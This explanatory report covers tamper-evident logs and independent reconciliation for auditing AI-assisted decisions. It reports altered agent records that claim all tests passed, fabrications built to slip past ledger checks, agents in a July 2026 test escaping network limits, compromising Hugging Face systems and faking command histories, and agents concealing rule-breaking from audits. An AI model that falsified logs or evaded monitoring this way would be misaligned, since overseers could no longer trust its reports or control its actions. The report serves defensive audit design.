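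RFC 3161 is a standard format for services that issue signed timestamps. If the agency had obtained a timestamp for the summary at 10:15, it could show that the text existed by then. A summary rewritten after the appeal could only get a later timestamp. The timestamp would not show when the model wrote the summary or whether the caseworker saw it. Haber and Stornetta caution that, in general, a timestamp is evidence only that a document has not been backdated.

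Timestamps also don't prevent the agency from keeping a second log. The agency could prepare two versions of the day's entries, have both final hashes stamped that evening, and decide later which version to show. The timestamping service receives only the hashes and has no reason to connect them.

### Checkpoints and logs with two versions

A checkpoint is a hash that covers the whole log at one moment and is stored with another party. It can be the root of a Merkle tree or the last hash of a chain. This single hash is enough to fix the contents of every earlier entry, as Kao (2026) argues for hash chains in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*. If two different logs of the same length ended in the same hash, an auditor working backwards from the end would reach a step where different inputs produced the same output, and finding such inputs is infeasible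 with a sound hash function. If the checkpoint also includes the number of entries, it rules out a longer or shorter log.

The protection depends on who holds the checkpoint. *Traceable World State* (2026), which describes a logging system for robots, warns that an attacker who can replace the log and all its outside checkpoints can construct a consistent false history. Some products let the operator decide where to keep the checkpoint. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which authorises AI agents' actions, supplies its latest hash on request, but the operator has to store it outside the system. Otherwise, someone with enough access can rewrite the whole log unnoticed.

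Comparing checkpoints can reveal that a log exists in two versions, which engineers call a fork or equivocation. Suppose the agency shows the claimant's lawyer a log with the original summary and shows the regulator one with the rewritten summary. Each version has correct hashes and a valid signature, so neither reader can find a fault alone. If they compare checkpoints for the same number of entries, the roots differ, and the two signatures prove that the agency issued both versions.

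Someone has to make the comparison, though. Crosby and Wallach assume that the log's operator is untrustworthy and require the people who submit events to pass the resulting checkpoints on to auditors, at least one of whom must be honest. Crosby and Wallach also say that no log design is tamper-evident if the operator knows that nobody will check a particular entry or checkpoint. The housing agency could print its latest root on every letter it sends. Thousands of people would then have copies, but this would help only if some of them, or an advice charity acting for them, compared the roots.

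The best-known system of this kind is Certificate Transparency, which protects the web. Browsers check a website's identity using a certificate issued by a certification authority, but authorities sometimes issue certificates to the wrong party. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) describes how authorities submit their certificates to public logs built as Merkle trees. The log's operator signs a promise to include each certificate within a set time. Website owners can watch the logs for certificates they never ordered, and anyone who holds a promise can demand proof that the certificate was included.

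Laurie and colleagues intend browsers eventually to refuse any certificate that no log has accepted. That rule, rather than the Merkle tree, gives the authorities a strong reason to log every certificate. A similar rule for the housing agency might make a refusal invalid unless the letter included a receipt from an outside log. One weakness of the design is that a log can show different versions to different readers. According to the specification, readers have to treat each log as a trusted third party until they can compare what they have seen, but it leaves open how they should do so.

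### What each layer caught in a test

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, a September 2026 paper on logs for AI agents, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner tested these mechanisms one layer at a time. They generated a log of 10,000 artificial events and attacked it at ten positions, eight spread through the log plus the last two entries. The table gives the share of positions at which each configuration exposed the attack.

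| Attack | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle tree | Chain, tree and outside checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deletion | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordering | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork | 0% | 0% | 100% |

A plain log exposed none of the attacks, and no configuration raised a false alarm. The hash chain missed edits and deletions only at the last entry, which is unprotected because each entry stores the hash of the previous entry but not its own. The 90% detection rate reflects nine of the ten positions tested. It is not a rate to expect in practice, because an edit at a random place in this log would hit the unprotected entry about once in 10,000 times.

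The Merkle tree closed that gap because the recorder had already stored a hash for every entry, including the last. This works only while the stored hashes survive. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that if an intruder takes over the computer and cuts off the end of the log, detecting the cut requires a copy kept elsewhere.

In the fork test, one history was recorded and its roots were stored outside the log. A separate recorder then recorded a competing history. Both histories were internally consistent, so checking either one alone did not reveal the fork. It was detectable because the competing history's roots differed from the stored ones at all ten positions. Hashing inside the log could not have revealed it, because a second log can be hashed just as correctly as the first.

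The outside party in this test was a public blockchain, a ledger copied across many computers that no single organisation controls. The recorder sent it one root for every 100 events. Based on measured usage and assumed prices, covering 100,000 events would cost $6,885 on the main Ethereum network and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. At one event per second, the recorder sends a root every 100 seconds, and an intruder can still alter the newest entries until it does. Sending a root every ten events would cut the wait to ten seconds and raise the cost on the cheaper network to $22.95.

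The agency probably doesn't need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend one when the parties have not agreed on a neutral third party, and say that a time-stamping service or a shared public log may be cheaper and simpler when they have. If claimants and the agency both trust an ombudsman, emailing the root to the ombudsman every day would serve much the same purpose. The root cannot be used to restore a lost record, so someone also has to keep copies of the entries.

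### Records lost before they are stored

A log can also lose entries without tampering. Software usually hands a new entry to the operating system, which may hold it in memory before writing it to disk. If the agency's system confirms the refusal at 10:16 and the power fails a moment later, the letter may go out even though the log has no entry for the decision. The remaining entries still form a valid chain, as they would after a truncation attack.

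Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, an August paper, asks whether a system confirms a decision before or after it has safely stored the record. An earlier paper by Beshane had described a system that logged in the background, with performance figures that the released software did not reproduce. The replacement makes the choice explicit. For each decision it returns a signed receipt identifying the record and stating whether the record is durable, meaning that it should survive a crash. The operator chooses between three modes:

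- *Buffered*: the system hands the record to the operating system and returns a receipt marked "not durable".
- *Data synchronisation*: it waits until the operating system reports that the record's data are on disk, then returns a receipt marked "durable".
- *Full synchronisation*: it also waits for the file's descriptive information, such as its modification time.

If a write fails, the system stops accepting decisions rather than leave a gap. After a restart, it discards a half-written final record but will not open a log with a damaged or missing record in the middle.

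Beshane measured how synchronisation affects speed on one Apple computer with four workers submitting requests. In buffered mode, the median request took 0.14 milliseconds and the system handled about 27,200 requests a second. With either kind of synchronisation, the median rose to 16 milliseconds and the rate fell to about 242 a second, roughly 112 times slower. Much of the 16 milliseconds was queueing, because the system writes records one at a time. With a single worker, the wait was about 4 milliseconds.

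This slowdown hardly matters for decisions like the housing agency's. At 242 records a second, the system could store one for each of 10,000 claims in under a minute, and a caseworker would not notice the delay. A payment network handling thousands of transactions a second might have to accept some risk of losing records or split them among several logs. The measurements come from one machine running one simple rule, and the records are durable only if the disk has actually stored what it reports as stored.

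The receipt is useful after a crash and in a dispute. A claimant who has kept one can ask the agency to produce the matching record. Without such receipts or an outside checkpoint, Beshane's system cannot detect that someone has restored an older valid copy of the whole log, or stop the holder of the signing key from maintaining two histories.

Overload can make a logging system lose more records than a crash would. When Zhao and colleagues tested the logging system Nitro under heavy load, it lost almost no events, while the systems they compared it with lost between 31% and 98%.

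### Which mechanism detects which threat

Merkle proofs can show that nobody removed an entry after the log committed to it but, like a hash chain, they cannot reveal an action that the software never logged. Some descriptions overstate what these tools can do. *Verifiable AI Provenance Framework (VAP)* (Kamimura, 2026), a draft submitted to the internet standards body IETF, for example, presents Merkle proofs as a way to verify that no records are missing.

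In the table below, a checkpoint covers only entries written before it, and a receipt covers only its own entry. "Unless recomputed" means the mechanism fails if someone recalculates the stored hashes after the change. Erasing old keys can prevent an intruder from doing that, but not an operator who kept copies of them.

| Threat | Hash chain alone | Merkle tree alone | Checkpoint held by another party | Signed receipt held by the person affected |
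|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | Unless recomputed | Unless recomputed | Yes | Yes |
| Deletion from the middle | Unless recomputed | Unless recomputed | Yes | Yes |
| Reordering | Unless recomputed | Unless recomputed | Yes | Yes |
| Truncation | No | Unless recomputed | Yes | Yes |
| Two versions | No | No | If the holders compare | If the holders compare |
| Loss in a crash | No | No | Only if lodged before the crash | Yes |
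| Never written | No | No | No | No |

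## Checking a record against an independent one

Hashes, checkpoints and receipts cannot reveal a refusal that the agency never logged. To find one, an auditor must compare the agency's log with an independent record of the same events, written by a party that the agency does not control. Accountants call this reconciliation, as when they check a firm's cash book against its bank statement.

### Comparing in both directions

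Suppose an auditor has the housing agency's log for March and a list from the outside company that posts its letters. They differ on three of four claims:

| Claim | Agency's log | Posting company's list | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2201 | Refusal sent 3 March | Refusal posted 3 March | The records agree |
| 2202 | Refusal sent 3 March | Nothing | The agency invented the entry or never sent the letter |
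| 2203 | Refusal sent 3 March | Refusal posted 17 March | Someone changed the date |
| 2204 | Nothing | Refusal posted 3 March | The agency left out a refusal |

Each record has three entries, so comparing totals would not reveal the discrepancies. The auditor has to look up every posted letter in the agency's log, which shows that the refusal of claim 2204 is missing, and then look up every logged refusal in the posting list, which shows that the entry for claim 2202 has no matching letter. The changed date shows up in both searches because the two records give different dates for the same refusal.

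A mismatch is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove misconduct. The letter for claim 2202 may be waiting in a mail room, and the posting company may have made the mistake about claim 2203. Accountants expect some differences of this kind, such as a cheque that the bank has not yet cleared.

The two records also need enough detail in common. To check a claim that every external action is logged, Zhao asks for an identifier that links each action across the records, plus the details that determine its effect, such as an email's recipient. A draft internet standard on authorising agents lists seven minimum audit fields. Zhao notes that these include the requested action but not the recipient. An auditor with only those fields would know that an agent sent an email, but might be unable to match it to a delivery in the mail gateway's record.

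### The Hearsay experiments

Dai and colleagues tested reconciliation on agents that repair software. Their benchmark, Hearsay, has fourteen tasks. Eight use synthetic data to recreate failures from real incidents, and six come from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs. The researchers ran each task twice in each of five harnesses with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 as the model, for a total of 140 runs of at most seven minutes each. They repeated these runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro and added 84 runs of three of the harnesses with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. During every run, they kept an independent record, which they call a ledger, outside the harness.

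The same researchers' review covers sixteen frameworks, including the five harnesses. All have public source code, so products such as Claude Code are left out. The review also covers nine properties besides checkable records. Two people rechecked 33 of the model's ratings and agreed with 26, one short of the 80% that the researchers had required in advance, so the researchers based no conclusions on those nine properties. The recheck did not include the finding that none of the frameworks keeps an independently checkable record, so that finding rests on the two language models' ratings. Those ratings matched for fifteen of the frameworks and differed for the other only over partial credit.

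Dai and colleagues produced 28 false records by altering what the harness aider wrote during its runs. In fourteen runs it left out the model's reply, and in the other fourteen it added a paragraph that the model never wrote, stating that every test had passed. The hash chain still verified every time because the harness computed the hashes from the false text.

The ledger also showed that SWE-agent, run exactly as released, leaves some tool calls out of its records. In its 28 runs with GPT-5.5, the model sent 412 tool calls, and 37 (9%) are missing from the saved records. SWE-agent had rejected 21 of these because the model sent several calls at once, and 14 because they contained a setting it does not accept. The researchers could not explain the other two.

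### What readers notice

Dai and colleagues tested whether an experienced reader could spot a false record without a ledger. They made 115 pairs of records, each with an original and an altered copy. In each copy, they removed one message, rewrote one (for example, by turning a failed test into a passed one) or inserted one that never existed. Three language models read the records one at a time, without knowing which were altered. The models also had outside evidence: the failing test's output before the run and the final changes to the code. People read samples for the question about the fault and every copy for the question about alterations.

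| Reader | Named the software fault | Called an altered copy altered | Called an unaltered record altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% of runs | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% of runs | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% of runs | 49% | 20% |
| People, by majority | 11 of 14 tasks | 37% | 10% |

The records helped the models find faults, which they named in at most 17% of runs when given only the final code. But a reader can understand what went wrong with the software without noticing that someone has altered the record. Gemini found the most alterations but also raised many false alarms. In a batch of 100 records with ten altered, it would flag eight or nine of the altered records and about 38 of the 90 unaltered ones.

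These rates apply to careful alterations. The researchers revised their method until a strong model, shown both copies side by side, could not reliably beat chance at picking the altered one. Cruder changes would presumably be easier to spot. The size of the change made little difference to Claude's detection rate, though, which stayed between 44% and 53%.

Missing messages were especially hard to notice. When asked directly whether aider's records were faithful, Claude rejected 7 of the 14 that were missing a reply and 5 of 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek rejected more of the faithful records than of the incomplete ones. Both did much better on the invented paragraph, which Claude flagged in all 14 records and DeepSeek in 11. But when asked only what had happened in the run, Claude quoted that paragraph as the agent's own report every time.

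The models also overstated how much of their evidence was corroborated. Each had to quote the passages behind its answers and label them as corroborated or as supported only by the agent's own statements. Dai and colleagues counted a passage as corroborated even if it was a tool's output that the harness had recorded. Even by this generous standard, Claude overstated the corroborated share by 18 percentage points, DeepSeek by 46 and Gemini by 55. An auditor who asks a language model to review a log should therefore not rely on the model's opinion of how well supported its findings are.

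### How the ledger works and what it caught

A harness has to contact the model and act on a computer, so Dai and colleagues placed the ledger at those two points. A proxy, a program that all traffic to the model has to pass through, copies every request and reply. On the computer itself, another program logs each process that starts and each file that changes. A short set of rules splits the harness's record into units: a piece of the agent's text, the details of a tool call, or a tool's output. Software then compares the units in both directions:

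- The omission check looks for each unit of the ledger in the harness's record and reports those that are missing.
- The invention check looks for each unit of the record in the ledger and reports those that have no match, which includes rewritten text.

Some text has no match for legitimate reasons. A harness may add its own notes, shorten a long output, or save a last tool result that it never sends to the model. The rules therefore exempt some units based on their position in the record or their relation to other text, but never on their wording. If certain phrases were exempt, a harness could get invented text past the check by including one of them.

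The checks found 109 of 115 alterations in records from the DeepSeek runs. They caught all 28 rewrites, 43 of 44 omissions and 38 of 43 inventions. The false-alarm rate is less certain, because the researchers wrote some exemptions after reading these records. The invention check flagged one of the 115 unaltered records with all the exemptions applied, but 37 with only the exemptions they had named beforehand.

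The GPT-5.5 runs are a fairer test because the researchers fixed every rule and exemption before the first run. The checks found 64 of 66 alterations, and the invention check flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. The omission check reported missing messages in 15 of those 84, and these were the tool calls that SWE-agent had dropped. When the researchers compared 199 unaltered records with the ledger of a different task, the invention check flagged every one, so its rules were not too lenient to flag anything. The researchers later ran the other two harnesses under the same rules and found 52 of 56 alterations, again with no false alarms from the invention check.

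Mechanical comparison did far better here than reading, but a match shows only that the agent sent a message, not that the message is true. If a model falsely tells the user that all tests passed, the sentence appears in both the ledger and the record, and neither check reports the false claim.

### What gets past the checks

Dai and colleagues gave a language model the rules, the exemptions and the ledger, and asked it to add fabrications that would escape detection. The 65 attempts with newly written text all failed, but the 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record all succeeded, because the check tested only whether the ledger contained the sentence. A repeated "all tests pass" could mislead readers about a later step. After the first of two rounds, the researchers changed the rule so that one ledger entry could no longer verify repeated statements by the agent.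 The new rule caught all 50 attempts in the second round, but also flagged 2 of 21 unaltered records from one harness that had previously caused no false alarms.

A harness can also give both the model and the auditor false information. In another experiment, a small program changed failed test results to passes before they reached the model or the harness's record, so the copied model traffic contained the same false results. The computer's own log still held the exit code, a number a program uses to report success or failure. Comparing exit codes exposed the false results in all eleven runs where they occurred and raised no alarm in fourteen runs with unaltered results. Because an exit code is only a number, it does not reveal other changes to a tool's output.

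The design assumes that the harness cannot write to the ledger or bypass the proxy to reach the model. In the GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers enforced this by making the proxy the harness's only network connection. They also assume an honest operator, since whoever runs the ledger could rewrite it. To check the operator, they obtained the model provider's own copies of all 708 model calls from these runs, and every copy matched the ledger exactly. Such copies may not always exist. In the later runs of the other two harnesses, the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls.

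These results come from short programming tasks under one operator. Exact matching suits agents because the model and harness exchange text that software can copy at a single point. A caseworker's decision has no such point, so the agency would have to reconcile the events around it, such as the summary the model produced and the letter that went out.

### Who can keep the second record

Few organisations will build a ledger like the one in Hearsay, but many of their systems and business partners already keep records of the same events. The best ones to check against are made at a point that every relevant action has to pass through.

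| Writer | What its record can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Mail gateway | Sender's account, recipient, time and a hash of each attachment | Messages sent by another route, and whether anyone approved them |
| Bank or payment system | Amount, payee, account and time | Reasons for a payment, and decisions that lead to no payment |
| Model provider | Text sent to the model and its reply | What the software did with the reply, and what a person saw or decided |
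| Counterparty, such as a claimant or customer | The letter, payment or message that arrived | Everyone else's cases, and the work behind the decision |

The housing agency could check its approved claims against the bank's payment records. A payment without an approved claim may point to fraud or a missing log entry. An approved claim without a payment may point to an invented approval or an unpaid claimant. Refusals produce no payment, so the auditor needs the posting list to check those.

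If the agency did not save the summary for the refused claim from 10:16, the model provider might still have a copy, and the reviewer could use it to confirm that the summary omitted the relative's letter. The reviewer still could not tell whether the agency's software displayed the whole summary. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies within 24 hours, but an appeal may arrive weeks later, when the provider might no longer have the summary.

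Each writer may also have reasons to be unreliable. A provider may not want to expose faults in its own model or embarrass a customer. A claimant may hide a letter that arrived on time. But the agency cannot easily edit what claimants hold, and an auditor can write to a random sample of claimants, as accountants do with a firm's customers.

### Missing crash data in Benavides v. Tesla

A lawsuit over a fatal crash shows why it matters who holds a copy of a record. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on, when he looked down for a dropped phone. The car hit a couple standing beside their parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo. Her family and Angulo sued Tesla. They wanted the collision snapshot, a file showing what the car's cameras had detected, but Tesla told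 them it did not have the data.

*Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, a Washington Post report by Thadani and Siddiqui, describes how the plaintiffs found the data. Right after the crash, the car had uploaded a data snapshot to Tesla, received confirmation, and marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas normally do. The Florida Highway Patrol had kept the car's computers. In 2024 the plaintiffs obtained them and hired a hacker known as greentheonly, who examined a forensic copy of the Autopilot computer's contents and within minutes found key data marked for deletion and proof that Tesla had received the snapshot.

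Accounts differ on what happened to Tesla's copy. Thadani and Siddiqui cite testimony from a Tesla engineer that someone at the company had probably deleted it from the central database. Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame* (2025) draws on trial transcripts and is openly hostile to the company. It credits the recovery to the plaintiffs' forensic engineer, Alan Moore, and states that he found the file's name, hash and location on Tesla's servers. According to Electrek, Tesla then produced the untouched file and logs showing that the company had stored it since the evening of the crash.

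Tesla denies hiding anything. Its lawyer, Joel Smith, called the company "clumsy" and said it could not find the data. He told the jury that Tesla had no reason to conceal a file that proved the driver had time to react. The plaintiffs' lawyers say the company acted deliberately. Judge Beth Bloom did not find sufficient evidence of intent, but ordered Tesla to repay what the plaintiffs had spent recovering the data.

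In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% liable and awarded $243 million against it. Insurance Journal (2026) reported in February that Bloom had refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla has appealed, arguing that the driver's recklessness, not a defect in the car, caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

Tesla's software wrote both the snapshot and the traces left in the car, so the traces were not an independent record in the sense used for the ledger. If the software had misidentified a pedestrian, both copies would have contained the same error. The plaintiffs could show that a file Tesla had reported as unavailable existed because the police, not Tesla, held the computers. Even so, they needed five years and an unusually skilled expert. Greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened access and that the same recovery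 would not be possible after a crash today.

### Why more audits can lead to more concealment

If an agent knows that someone may check its work, it can respond by following the rules or by hiding its violations better. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, an economics working paper from October, model this choice. An agent that breaks a rule gains something, may pay a cost to conceal the violation, and risks a penalty if an audit detects it. In a simplified form of the model, breaking the rule pays when:

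g − c − q × d × S > 0

Here g is the gain, c the amount spent on concealment, q the probability of an audit, d the probability that an audit detects the violation, and S the penalty. Suppose the gain is 10, the penalty is 100, and an audit detects an open violation 80% of the time. If the agent spends 4 on rewriting its log, the detection rate falls to 20%. The table gives the agent's expected payoff at three audit rates.

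| Agent's choice | 5% audited | 15% audited | 35% audited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the rule | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Break it openly | 6 | −2 | −18 |
| Break it and rewrite the log | 5 | 3 | −1 |

At a 5% audit rate, the agent breaks the rule openly, and the chance of catching it is 4% (5% × 80%). Tripling the rate to 15% leads the agent to rewrite the log, and the chance falls to 3% (15% × 20%). An operator who looked only at the number of detected violations might conclude that behaviour had improved. At 35%, neither kind of violation is worth the risk, so the agent follows the rule.

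A larger penalty can replace frequent audits. With a penalty of 1,000, auditing slightly more than 3% of actions is enough to deter both kinds of violation. But if the agent can spend 4 to erase all the evidence, audits find nothing, so d is zero and the agent gains 6 from the violation whatever the penalty or audit rate. An independent record helps because an audit can still find evidence there after the agent rewrites its own log.

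Gans and Holden identify two further conditions for rare audits to work. The penalty must be able to exceed the reward for the task, since an agent that can lose only that reward may have nothing to lose by breaking the rule. The agent also must not be able to learn in advance whether an audit will happen. If it can spend resources to find out, rare audits with severe penalties are the most vulnerable, because the agent can break the rule whenever it learns that nobody will check.

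The paper applies the model to an incident in July 2026, when agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests escaped their network restrictions and compromised parts of the AI company Hugging Face's systems. Many of the agents already had the answers they were supposed to find, but expected a check on how they had obtained them and looked for ways to defeat it. Some developed ways to make a command history appear to show different actions. OpenAI's grader made no such check. Evidence of the main violation survived, and Gans and Holden attribute the failure of deterrence to the other two conditions: the agents could lose no more than credit for the task if disqualified, and the grader was fixed in advance, so they could benefit from learning about it.

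The mathematics predicts how agents behave if they weigh gains against penalties. The incident is consistent with that prediction, but nobody has tested whether changing the audit rate affects deployed agents in this way. Gans and Holden acknowledge that a penalty written into an agent's training might not change which action it prefers. They also suggest giving agents credit for stopping when a task has no permitted solution. This reduces the gain from a violation and does not depend on detecting violations.

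The same incentives apply to people. If caseworkers know that auditors check whether they opened every document, some may click through the file without reading it. More frequent checks of the document log would encourage this, but a check of their written reasons against the file would be harder to pass without reading it.

### Collusion, cost and privacy

An independent record is useless as a check if the people who keep it help to falsify it. The posting company could delete letters from its list at the agency's request, and the auditor would find that the two records agree. A third record makes this harder, particularly if it comes from people whose interests conflict with the agency's, such as the claimants who received the letters.

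AI systems that audit each other may fail together even if they don't collude. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) considers an agent that checks invoices and a second agent that an internal audit team uses to repeat the checks. If both agents run on the same family of models, use the same software connections and read the same provider's logs, the paper grades the audit no higher than letting the first agent review itself. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note that fools one agent would probably fool the other. If each agent had a 10% chance of missing the problem and their errors were independent, both would miss it only 1% of the time. Using different vendors and separate tools brings the rate of shared misses closer to that figure, although the paper acknowledges that agents might still find covert ways to coordinate. The paper bases its argument on the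 design of the audit and doesn't test it experimentally.

The cost of checking records depends mostly on how much someone has to read. Hall and Thompson (2026) report in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that the evaluation group METR spent about $400,000 on AI usage to analyse the Hugging Face incident, in which agents left some 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. Reconciliation is much cheaper because a program can match the records and people need to read only the differences. In Hearsay, the proxy added a median of about 1.2 milliseconds to each model call. The ledger needed at least 1.08 times the storage of the records it checked. As the researchers stored it, it took 2.78 times, because some harnesses rewrite their whole file at every step. Investigating mismatches could cost an organisation more than the added delay or storage, especially until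 it works out which differences are harmless.

Privacy is a stronger objection. A full copy of the traffic between the housing agency and its language model would contain claimants' bank details, letters and family circumstances. The agency would have to protect this second copy from theft as well. Dai and colleagues used synthetic data and public code, so their experiment avoided this problem.

The second record often doesn't need the full content. The posting company can list claim numbers and dates, and a mail gateway can keep an attachment's hash instead of the attachment. But hashes match only if the two texts are identical, so a harmless difference in spacing would look like a rewrite unless both writers first put the text into a standard form. Hashing also gives little protection to short or predictable data. Someone who obtained the hash of a risk score between 0.00 and 1.00 could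 hash all 101 possible scores and see which one matched. If both writers computed the hash with a secret key that the auditor also held, outsiders couldn't do this, but the writers still could.

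## Recording who contributed what to a joint decision

An outside record can confirm that the housing agency posted the refusal, and the model provider's copy can show what the summary contained. Neither reveals how much of the decision was the caseworker's own. To estimate that, a reviewer needs several records from the minutes around the decision:

| Record | What it could show about the 10:16 refusal | What it leaves open |
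|---|---|---|
| The model's output as displayed | How the summary was worded, and that it omitted the relative's letter | Whether the caseworker read it |
| The caseworker's view beforehand | Whether the caseworker already meant to refuse | Whether this was a considered view or a quick guess |
| Time spent and documents opened | That the letter stayed closed | What the caseworker had read on another day |
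| Edits to the model's text | Which sentences the caseworker rewrote | Whether the caseworker checked the other sentences |
| Overrides | How often this caseworker rejects the model's advice | Whether the advice was wrong in those cases |
| The final decision | The outcome, and whose account entered it | What led to it |

A view entered at 10:15 would come too late, because it may already reflect the score that appeared at 10:14.

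### Why a 95% agreement rate does not show deference

Suppose the agency's model recommends approving or refusing each claim, and caseworkers end up following 95% of its recommendations. They may be deferring to the model, or they may have reached the same decisions without it. Here are two offices with the same agreement rate:

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| First view matched the recommendation | 950 | 700 |
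| First view differed, then switched to the recommendation | 0 | 250 |
| First view differed and stayed different | 50 | 50 |
| Final agreement | 95% | 95% |

Office A's caseworkers never changed their minds, while Office B's changed theirs in 250 of the 300 cases (83%) where they first disagreed with the model. A log that holds only recommendations and final decisions would not show this difference.

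Even the 83% doesn't prove that Office B has a problem. A caseworker who rechecks the file because of the model's recommendation and finds an overlooked payslip has a good reason to switch. Automation bias, which the EU AI Act's article on human oversight mentions by name, is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. To look for it, the agency also has to find out which recommendations were right. If a careful second review found that the model was right in 220 of the 250 switches, caseworkers gave up a correct view in the other 30. Those 30 cases deserve a closer look, as do cases where the caseworker and the model were both wrong from the start, which a count of switches would miss.

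Frequent overrides are no better as evidence of care, since a caseworker can reject advice as thoughtlessly as accept it.

### The weight of advice

When the judgement is a number, psychologists who study advice can measure how far a person moved towards it:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose a caseworker estimates a 40% chance that a claimant is ineligible, then sees the model's estimate of 80% and settles on 70%. The weight of advice is (70 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 0.75, so the caseworker moved three quarters of the way to the model's estimate. A weight of 0 means the caseworker ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it.

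An ordinary log would hold only the advice of 80 and the final judgement of 70. If the caseworker had started at 60, the weight given to the advice would be 0.5, and if they had started at 70, it would be 0. Without a judgement recorded before the advice, nobody can tell whether a caseworker moved most of the way towards the advice or didn't move at all.

The measure is undefined when the first judgement equals the advice, and erratic when the two are close. A caseworker who starts at 78, sees advice of 80 and ends at 70 gets a weight of −4. Averages can also mislead. If half the caseworkers adopt the model's figure and half ignore it, the average is 0.5, the same as if everyone had moved halfway towards it. Caseworkers may also revise an estimate simply because they looked at the file twice. To separate that from the effect of the advice, the agency could have some caseworkers review the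 file again without the advice and measure how much their estimates change.

Asking caseworkers for a first judgement takes time and may change their behaviour, because someone who has written down 40% may be reluctant to abandon it. The agency could ask for one on a random 5% of claims, or 500 out of 10,000. This would be enough to estimate how much weight caseworkers generally give the model, but it would be little help to a claimant appealing a refusal unless their claim was in the sample.

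### How Draft One writes a police report

Police forces in the United States face the same problem with reports that AI drafts for officers. The best-documented product is Draft One, from the body-camera maker Axon. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes the process:

1. The officer stops recording. The camera uploads its audio, and software transcribes it.
2. The officer selects the recording and enters the type of incident, the severity of the charge and whether there was an arrest. They can also type or speak extra details.
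3. The software generates a narrative from the transcript and these details, with bracketed gaps where information is missing.
4. The officer edits the narrative and types their name under a statement that they have reviewed it. They then submit the report or paste the text into another records system.

In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, published an investigation of Axon's Draft One based on police records and Axon's manuals. The EFF found that the product used a variant of ChatGPT and worked from the audio but not the video. The log recorded that an officer had requested a draft, signed the statement or changed the settings, but it contained none of the text. Draft One did not save its first draft or any later version, and the draft disappeared when the officer closed the window.

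As a result, nobody could tell from the records which sentences the officer had written. EFF gives the example of a report stating that a suspect "made a threatening gesture". The officer may have seen the gesture and added it, or the model may have generated the phrase from the audio alone. A defence lawyer would want to know which, but the only source would be the officer's memory.

Many departments could not list the reports written with Draft One. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that such reports were not searchable. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office found more than 3,000 from about four months, but only because it required a disclosure in each report and could search for the words "draft one". But when the police in Frederick, Colorado, struggled to answer a journalist's request, an Axon representative exported the data for them and wrote that the company tracked such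 reports internally.

Axon has openly explained why it discards the drafts. At a product roundtable quoted by EFF, the manager responsible for its generative AI said that "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police customers and attorneys' offices. He also presented the lack of extra copies "floating around" as an advantage. A colleague compared Draft One to a word processor, since nobody expects an officer to save every version of a report. Ars Technica's *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used* includes a statement from Axon making a similar argument, that Draft One mirrors the existing process, in which police keep only the final, approved report.

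The comparison with a word processor is weak. The officer writes every version of a typed report, so discarding the early ones does not hide who wrote the final text. Draft One, however, generates the first version, and EFF argues that the machine's version and the officer's should count as two records. The worry about disclosure is more reasonable, because a defence lawyer could present an error in the draft as an earlier, contradictory statement by the officer, even if the officer never believed it.

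### What California requires and what Axon now keeps

California's SB 524 requires a police agency to keep the first draft of a report written with AI, meaning the initial narrative "produced solely by artificial intelligence", for as long as it keeps the official report (AGORA, *California SB 524*). The draft does not count as an officer's statement. The official report must disclose that AI helped to write it, name the program, and carry the officer's signature confirming that the facts are true. Governor Newsom signed the law on 10 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Police1, a news site for police officers. Utah's law requires less than California's, and as EFF describes it, officers there must add a disclaimer and certify that they checked the report.

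The California law also requires a limited audit trail, which must identify the person who used the AI and any footage used in the report. According to a California Legislature analysis, amendments in the Assembly narrowed these requirements.

When Newsom signed the law, EFF pointed out that departments using Draft One could not comply unless Axon changed the product or officers saved the drafts themselves. Axon has since changed it, and the May 2026 user guide describes a feature, dated December 2025, that lets US agencies keep the original drafts. The feature is off by default because, Axon says, agencies should first update their policies and retention schedules.

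| Item | Draft One, according to the May 2026 guide | SB 524 |
|---|---|---|
| First AI draft | Kept if the agency turns the setting on | Agency must keep it |
| Details the officer typed or spoke beforehand | Not kept, though the log shows whether the officer gave any | No requirement |
| Versions between the first draft and the final report | Not kept | No requirement |
| Who requested the draft | Logged | Agency must log it |
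| Which recordings went into it | Logged | Agency must log any footage used |

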